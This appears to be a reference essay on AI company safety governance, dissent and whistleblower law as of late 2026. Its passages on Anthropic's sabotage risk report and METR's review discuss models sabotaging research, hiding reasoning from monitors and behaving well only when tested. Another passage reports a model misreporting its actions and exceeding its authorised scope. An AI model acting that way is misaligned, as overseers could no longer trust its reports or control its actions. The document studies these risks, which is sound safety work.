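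Sometimes the dispute is about the rules themselves. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met, roughly, when AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July. Since the July change, AI tools that greatly speed up research don't count if overall progress is flat or slowing for other reasons. On 9 November, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true.

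Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no feedback step for changes to its own wording. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that only a few of the policy's commitments matter, and that these include the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can block a big advance. He also thought that the whole arrangement depends on trusting the company, since Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. That seems right, though Anthropic logs each change in public, which at least lets people see when the rules changed.

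### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders" whose recommendations OpenAI's executives accept or reject. The group uses two reports to judge the remaining risk. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how OpenAI checked them.

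OpenAI's announcement of this process mentions neither the board nor employees who disagree. In the framework itself, OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Anyone who thinks the company is breaking the framework can use OpenAI's policy for raising concerns. These provisions help staff find out what the group concluded, but people outside the group have no formal chance to comment before it reports, so a dissenter who wants to influence the recommendation needs to be a member or know one.

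A dissenter could use the clause on rivals in OpenAI's framework. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and establish that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change this clause. Anthropic, by comparison, requires executives to convince the board before they use the argument from competition.

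### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a response plan when a model nears a dangerous capability. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve the plan, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the September 2025 version, Google may release a model that has reached such a capability only after a governance body finds its *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, to be adequate. The same rule applies to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The framework doesn't mention asking staff for their views or recording disagreement. Because it lists the councils only as examples, outsiders can't tell which of them would hear an objection to a given model.

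Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, research and product teams review the assessment of a model's risks, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. Refusal isn't one of those three outcomes, though Meta separately commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level of risk. The framework doesn't name the leaders or describe how they handle a dissenting review.

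Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, relies in its August 2025 framework on "risk owners", people responsible for a particular danger such as hacking. Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. xAI also mentions surveying employees about how they expect AI to develop. It could add a question about whether they think the next model is ready.

Google has long reviewed products before launching them and probably does more than it publishes, so a public document with little detail doesn't prove that its practice is weak. But an employee who wants to object can only hold a company to what it has written down.

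### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

The best public example of an AI company collecting criticism of its own safety argument comes from an exercise with no release at stake. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative and that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as spoiling safety experiments or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company wrote the report as practice, because the model had not reached the threshold at which its policy would require one.

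The report rests on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no consistent dangerous goals. The team then considered nine ways sabotage could happen, from back doors in code to bad advice to governments, and asked how far each claim, along with Anthropic's monitoring, ruled them out.

Two groups criticised the argument in writing. The first was Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose review was written by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by a member of the report's team, the reviewers had all the same information as the report's team, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. They disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. The second was METR, an outside evaluator that had no financial relationship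 with Anthropic. It received a draft on 20 August and worked with Anthropic's staff through a shared chat channel.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts objections by how much they matter. A minor issue almost certainly would not change the conclusion, a significant one adds real uncertainty to a claim, and a critical one would probably change the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. After Anthropic revised the report, the review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. None was critical. More companies should sort objections this way, because it shows executives which ones they have to address before going ahead.

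Two of the remaining significant issues concerned what a model might leave out of its written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would have to think its plans through in writing, where monitors could read them. METR thought that a model might not need to write down something as simple as a hidden goal, especially if its training had discouraged it from writing such things. A model could also learn to recognise a safety test and behave well during it without writing that it had noticed, which would weaken the tests behind Anthropic's third claim. The last significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which depends on the company's precautions. METR still thought the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

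METR's question about how much Anthropic's training had shaped the model's written reasoning was as useful as any of these objections. Such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. Anthropic says the exercise also led it to change how it trains later models, to make their reasoning easier to monitor.

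To check whether the company's answers matched what its staff believed, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication. It found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is very weak evidence, but the method is good because comparing the official account with what employees privately think is one of the few ways to find unvoiced dissent. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of its policy, which doesn't rule out that some employees simply disagreed.

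The authors wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, and that they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. An appendix lists ways to improve the safeguards and the report. They did not publish a reply to each objection, like the one a manager at the NRC has to write on the non-concurrence form.

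Two more things limit what can be learned from the pilot. Both reviews agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, so it remains unknown how the company would respond to a review that called the risk too high. The review also came too late to affect a release. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, the review took almost ten weeks, and in the meantime Anthropic released two newer models that the report doesn't cover. Anthropic noted that both newer models had shown warning signs of recognising when they were being tested, which was close to what METR was worried about.

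Later reviews were more critical. METR (2026) followed the same process for Claude Opus 4.6, publishing reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report. It then reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the model posed very little risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one. Keeping the original matters because if an objection disappears once the company has fixed the problem, the public record shows only agreement, and readers can't tell how much the criticism achieved.

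Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. An AI model may well spot errors that tired humans miss, but its agreement is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the report is partly an assessment of whether to trust the models. Once AI systems do much of the analysis, Anthropic's own policy requires assessors to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

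### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, that the company had decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026), OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. In testing, the new model misled people more often than its predecessor did. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and that it exceeded its authorised scope without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

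The cancellation is better evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can win a dispute over a release than any framework is. It was expensive, because the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. OpenAI held the model back because it was less honest than the previous one, not because it had a dangerous new capability. A framework built around catastrophic capabilities might not have caught that problem, and someone had to argue that it was enough to stop the launch.

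It is unknown who argued against the release. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against it, whether executives accepted or overrode anybody's advice, or whether the board's committee took part. The case therefore shows that the company can stop a release, but not how it reaches that decision. OpenAI also had reasons for caution unrelated to internal critics. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due later that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so anyone who objected will probably have to object again when its successor is ready.

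### The Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), adding that research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW, which had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, concluded that the two sides disagree only about what to call the arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for each risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since the winter, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

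There is a decent case for the change. A central risk team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on, and its assessors may know less about the models than the engineers do. Putting the biology expert in the team that builds the safeguards makes it easier to raise doubts early, when they take little effort to address.

For dissent, the case against placing safety experts inside product teams is stronger than the case for it. An expert inside a product team depends on that team's managers for promotion, a problem that NASA's separate chain of command avoids. Splitting the subjects among experts can also create a hidden profile, where a danger becomes clear only when people combine what they each know. The expert on hacking might accept a model's skill on the assumption that its monitors work, while a colleague accepts weak monitors on the assumption that the model can't do much harm.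 The Safety Advisory Group could still combine these views if it has the time and sees all the evidence.

The effect of the reported change is hard to judge because OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra about a week later. The new arrangement did not prevent that cautious decision, but the people who made it may have learned to make such decisions under the old one. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

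### What OpenAI's directors were not told

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board, which was a non-profit's, controlled the company at the time, and nobody could formally overrule it. Within days more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, and a third, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the board and later the company.

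The directors gave almost no explanation at the time, which was probably as important as any other reason they lost the staff's support. Toner gave one in May 2024 on the TED AI Show podcast. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

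*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, gives more detail on the last point. In late 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that approved releases. Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

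The board learned that a safety review had been skipped only through a chance conversation with an employee, who apparently assumed the directors already knew. This resembles the Challenger launch, and it suggests that a board should ask for the record of each safety approval, including any that were waived, rather than depend on the chief executive to mention them.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary. The conclusion is consistent with Toner's account, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they can't rely on what he tells them about safety.

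Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. He said he had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If a founder and board member felt he had to go around the chief executive in secret, most employees probably felt no safer raising objections.

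Since then OpenAI has set up the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on it at first but no longer does. The committee can only act on what it hears about, and it isn't publicly known whether it regularly sees the objections that executives have overruled.

### The four questions, company by company

The table applies the four questions from the start of this reference to objections to a release that don't allege a broken rule. Reports of broken rules have their own, better-developed channels.

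| | Who is asked | Who must answer | What is recorded | What happens to the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts on each risk report, with at least 200 staff seeing the full text | Nobody, though the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide with the feedback in front of them | Feedback goes to the board and the Trust; some reviews are public | Protection from retaliation covers reports of broken rules; nothing specific for critics of a report |
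| OpenAI | Members of the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody; leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation | The group's decision and reasoning, with a summary for staff who ask | A policy for raising concerns; nothing specific for overruled advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | Nobody | No provision for disagreement | No provision |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with others as needed | Nobody | No provision for disagreement | No provision |
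| xAI | Staff, in a survey about AI's future | Nobody; risk owners are responsible for their areas | No provision for disagreement | Protection for anonymous reports of breaches |

The second column would be the easiest to fix. Anthropic already gathers the criticism and OpenAI already writes down its reasoning, so either could add a page to each release decision with the strongest objection in the objector's words, the answer, and the name of the executive who gave it. With a release every few weeks, this would take a few hours a month.

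## Reporting channels and legal protection for staff

Employees who think a release is unwise have few formal rights at any AI company. They have more if they think the company has broken a rule, because companies run hotlines for such reports and some laws forbid punishing the people who use them. In other industries, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for stronger laws. Hotlines are probably less effective at exposing bad safety decisions than at exposing fraud, because fraud leaves false records for an investigator to find.

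### A report at Anthropic

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, who found that a team had restarted a training run without the promised controls, works at Anthropic. The company has a whistleblowing policy, which it published in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it. AIWI praised the company for publishing the policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, although California's law on the subject took effect two weeks later.

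The engineer first has to work out whether the policy applies. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and lawbreaking under policies that were still private when AIWI wrote. If the company promised the controls only in a model's system card, or in the separate framework it keeps to comply with California law, this may be the wrong channel. The engineer also needs the right version of the scaling policy, because Anthropic revises it often. A company could spare people this work by accepting every report in one place and sorting them itself.

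Employees and board members can file reports. Research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models apparently can too, though AIWI still wanted the company to confirm the extent of their access. Including them would be valuable because outside testers see a lot and most laws don't cover them.

The engineer can file anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm that runs hotlines for many companies. The software hides the sender's name, but the contents of the report may reveal it. If only four people had opened the log that proves the breach, quoting it narrows the possible senders to those four. Leaving it out protects the engineer but gives the investigator less evidence. The engineer can instead suggest where to look, for example by asking the investigator to compare the settings of every restarted run that month with the list of required controls. Restricting evidence to fewer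 people, as Anthropic did with its risk reports in July, makes anonymity harder to keep.

The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. He is a good choice for a lapse by a training team, because he knows the policy and has the authority to stop the run. But a report that a release broke the policy would reach one of the two people who approved it. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister and, like Kaplan, a co-founder. If an engineer suspects the officer but doesn't say so in the first line, the report may go to him as usual. A stronger arrangement would send such cases to a director who doesn't work for the company.

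Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and says it will check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and outside reviews. AIWI knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly committed to reviewing its own reporting system. Anthropic also describes internal reports about the scaling policy as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. The law matters because a company's promise is often unenforceable. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them for almost any reason, and AIWI notes that internal policies usually don't change that. If Anthropic did punish the engineer, the remedy would probably have to come from a statute.

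### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and made its policy for raising concerns public that October. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) is broader than Anthropic's because it also covers safety concerns that involve no broken rule, such as "insufficient mitigations" for a known risk. Staff can take these concerns to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, though OpenAI prefers them to start with ordinary discussion.

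The two kinds of report go through different processes. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks that the assigned team has no conflict of interest, gathers documents and interviews people. It normally updates the reporter within 30 days. In cases that involve retaliation or harassment, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them. This follow-up takes little effort, and other companies should copy it.

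OpenAI reviews safety concerns but stresses that these reviews are not formal investigations. Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Someone who shows that the Safety Advisory Group saw the wrong test results could get a decision reopened. But if the group saw the correct results and weighed them badly, Compliance could truthfully reply that the right people had decided. Nobody at OpenAI has to answer the argument itself, whereas a manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to.

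The boundary between the tracks is also awkward. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and counts intentional breaches of its AI policies as misconduct. If a team skipped a required test by accident, the case could therefore go to the track without an investigation, although an accidental omission can be just as dangerous. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That is reasonable in principle, but a manager who gave someone a bad review out of resentment would describe it the same way.

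### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation in general terms. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. A policy that applies only to employees does not seem to require secrecy. Outsiders often spot gaps that staff would otherwise discover only when they needed the policy, as AIWI did with Anthropic's.

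AIWI ranks companies by how much they disclose about their reporting policies. A company that only says it has a policy is at Level 0, and one that publishes the full text is at Level 1. Level 2 requires publishing results, such as how many reports came in and how many of the people who made them faced retaliation. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were at Level 1, and no major AI company had reached Level 2.

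### The risk of reporting internally

Most people who report wrongdoing tell their employer first. AIWI cites American securities cases from 2021, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had done so. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator: (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

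In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects only whistleblowers who have gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who told only a manager before being fired had no claim under it. The newer AI laws and bills avoid this problem by covering internal reports too.

### The law in December 2026

**California.** The state's general whistleblower law protects workers who report lawbreaking to the government or within their company. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and adds rules for AI. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (METR, 2026). A company may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a breach of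 the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate.

SB 53 protects staff from punishment for reporting only if their work involves assessing risks, managing safety or responding to incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary. An engineer who builds data centres and notices a security hole may not be covered, nor may an outside tester. Large companies must also run an anonymous channel for covered staff, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and send a quarterly summary of reports and responses to all officers and directors except those a report accuses. A court can order the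 company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a case.

The quarterly summary partly solves the problem with Anthropic's routing, since outside directors should now learn of a report even if it accuses Kaplan or the president, but employees can't check what the summary contained. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to the press.

**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not protect whistleblowers. The original bill did, but legislators removed the provision before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Since 2022, however, New York's general labour law has protected private-sector workers who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the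 conduct breaks a law.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a whistleblower loses a job, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces imminent danger. OpenAI summarises these conditions in an appendix for its European staff.

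The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their name. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce the EU Whistleblower Directive's protections against an American employer.

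No federal law specifically protects private-sector staff who warn about AI dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself in the Senate by unanimous consent, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress, with Democratic majorities, meets in January. Supporters could then reintroduce the whistleblower bill, since several of its original sponsors are Democrats.

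The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Someone punished for a report could get their job back with double back pay, and would need to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. One concerns employees of outside testing organisations, who have no contract of their own with the AI company and so probably aren't covered. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

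### Grave risks that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can take grave risks with an AI model without breaking any law. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, writing that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Legislators have tried to close this gap by making more conduct unlawful, so that reporting it is protected, and by directly protecting people who warn of danger.

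SB 53 protects staff who raise safety concerns in two ways. It requires large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so staff who report that a company has broken its framework are reporting a breach of the law. It also protects reports of danger directly, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The AI Act relies mostly on the first approach. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a worker who reports that a company has neglected one may well be reporting a breach.

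The table shows how these laws would apply to three reports an employee might make. This is an interpretation based on the text of the laws, and a court could disagree.

| What the employee reports | California's general law | SB 53 | New York labour law | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Yes | Yes, for safety staff | Probably | Probably | Only if it ignored a danger or broke federal law |
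| A model could help someone kill thousands, and the company has followed every rule | No | Yes, for safety staff | Probably | Only if the company neglected its duty to reduce the risk | Yes, if the company responded badly |
| Agents under test could escape and do $20 million of damage to another company | No | No | Unclear | As above | Unclear |

The last row resembles the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government. They prefer the federal bill's phrase, a "substantial and specific danger", to California's casualty threshold. That wording has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

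I think they are right about the threshold. An employee has to estimate the size of a disaster before speaking, when they may have only a suspicion about a monitor. But the federal bill has its own problem, because the employee would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the law doesn't apply. Three of the four authors also wrote the article with the Hugging Face example, and one of them, Karl Koch, runs AIWI, so these publications amount to one expert view.

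Legal protection for warnings of danger might lead companies to hire fewer safety researchers. Their job consists largely of giving such warnings, so almost any dismissal of a researcher could result in a lawsuit. British law offers a reasonable compromise. Since 1999 it has protected workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. It sets a low bar for telling the employer, a higher one for telling a regulator and the highest for telling the public. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff already have this protection.

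### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It came shortly after reports that departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements, contract terms that forbid criticism of the company, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI responded by pointing to its hotline and its new safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

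1. Don't use contracts to stop people criticising the company over risks, and don't take away earned pay for such criticism.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

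| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No contracts against criticism | Mostly met. It dropped the terms and released most former staff | Mostly met. It dropped the terms and won't enforce old ones against safety concerns | No public commitment |
| 2. Anonymous route | Partly met. The company runs the line, and concerns can reach a board committee | Partly met. Reports go to a company officer | Partly met, because SB 53 requires an anonymous channel |
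| 3. Open criticism | Partly met. It encourages internal debate but offers no clear right to speak in public | Partly met, on the same grounds | No public commitment |
| 4. Publishing as a last resort | Not met, except where EU law applies | No public commitment | No public commitment |

The companies have made the most progress on the first request, after public embarrassment. Most of the progress on the second came from SB 53. No company's channel leads to an independent expert organisation, and none lets an outsider verify that it is anonymous.

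The fourth request is the hardest to grant. OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security. Few companies would let each employee decide when the other routes have failed. A company could let an outside body decide instead, which would also satisfy most of the second request.

### Reading a hotline with no reports

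Boards regularly hear statements like Anthropic's assurance to METR that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach. These statements are not necessarily good news, because breaches can go unreported.

Suppose 20 people at a company have a serious concern, and each decides independently whether to use the hotline. If each has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^20, or 36%. If staff trust the hotline more and each has a 30% chance of reporting, it is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. So a lack of reports is strong evidence that fewer than 20 people have such a concern only if staff trust the hotline.

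A reporting line may also receive no reports because nobody has a concern. Suppose a director starts out thinking it equally likely that 20 people are worried or that nobody is. After a quarter with no reports on the rarely used line, the probability that 20 people are worried falls only from 50% to 26%. On the well-used line, it falls below 0.1%. But if all 20 would make the same choice about reporting, as close colleagues may, even the well-used line has a 70% chance of receiving no reports.

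Often only a few people, rather than twenty, will have seen the evidence of a safety problem. In that case, it is likely that none of them will report it, even if the company has a good hotline.

| People with a concern | Chance of silence if each reports with probability 0.05 | Chance of silence if each reports with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 49% |
| 5 | 77% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | under 0.1% |

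A safety hotline may get few reports because staff raise their concerns elsewhere or because they keep quiet. The best way for a company to find out which is an anonymous survey, run by an outside firm, that asks whether people had a serious safety concern in the past year, whom they told and what happened. For example, the survey might find that 18 of 300 researchers had a concern. Twelve raised it in a meeting or chat channel and got an answer, one used the hotline, and five told nobody. The hotline would look almost unused, much as it would if all 18 had kept quiet, even though most of the concerns were heard. The board should ask about the five people who told nobody.

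Other data can help between surveys. Staff who use the same line to report harassment or expense fraud know it exists and trust it to some extent. NAVEX's benchmarks have put the typical volume at about 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees, so a company of 4,000 would expect around 60 of all kinds. A company can also send test reports to see whether they reach the right person, and ask departing staff about concerns they never reported. A high share of anonymous reports means that staff trust the anonymity but may not trust the promise against retaliation. AIWI recommends publishing such figures, along with retaliation rates and how satisfied reporters were.

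SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an anonymized summary of reports from covered employees each year, beginning in 2027. A low total will need careful interpretation.

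## Confidentiality rules and the dismissal of critics

Employers can lawfully dismiss people who leak secrets, but in some places they can't lawfully dismiss people who warn of danger. Safety researchers can easily appear to be doing both, because their work often involves discussing secret systems with outside experts. When a company fires one of them, it can say it was enforcing a rule and the researcher can say the rule was a pretext, and outsiders rarely see the evidence that would show who is right.

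### Three researchers and a suspected leak

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a 2025 paper, which Wang also signed, urging companies to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown of frontier development. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

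That summer, staff at several companies were discussing model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the break-in, so Korbak was also in touch with him, through OpenAI's chat system and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

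On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him. They found some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

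The three researchers OpenAI fired each report hearing a different reason. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

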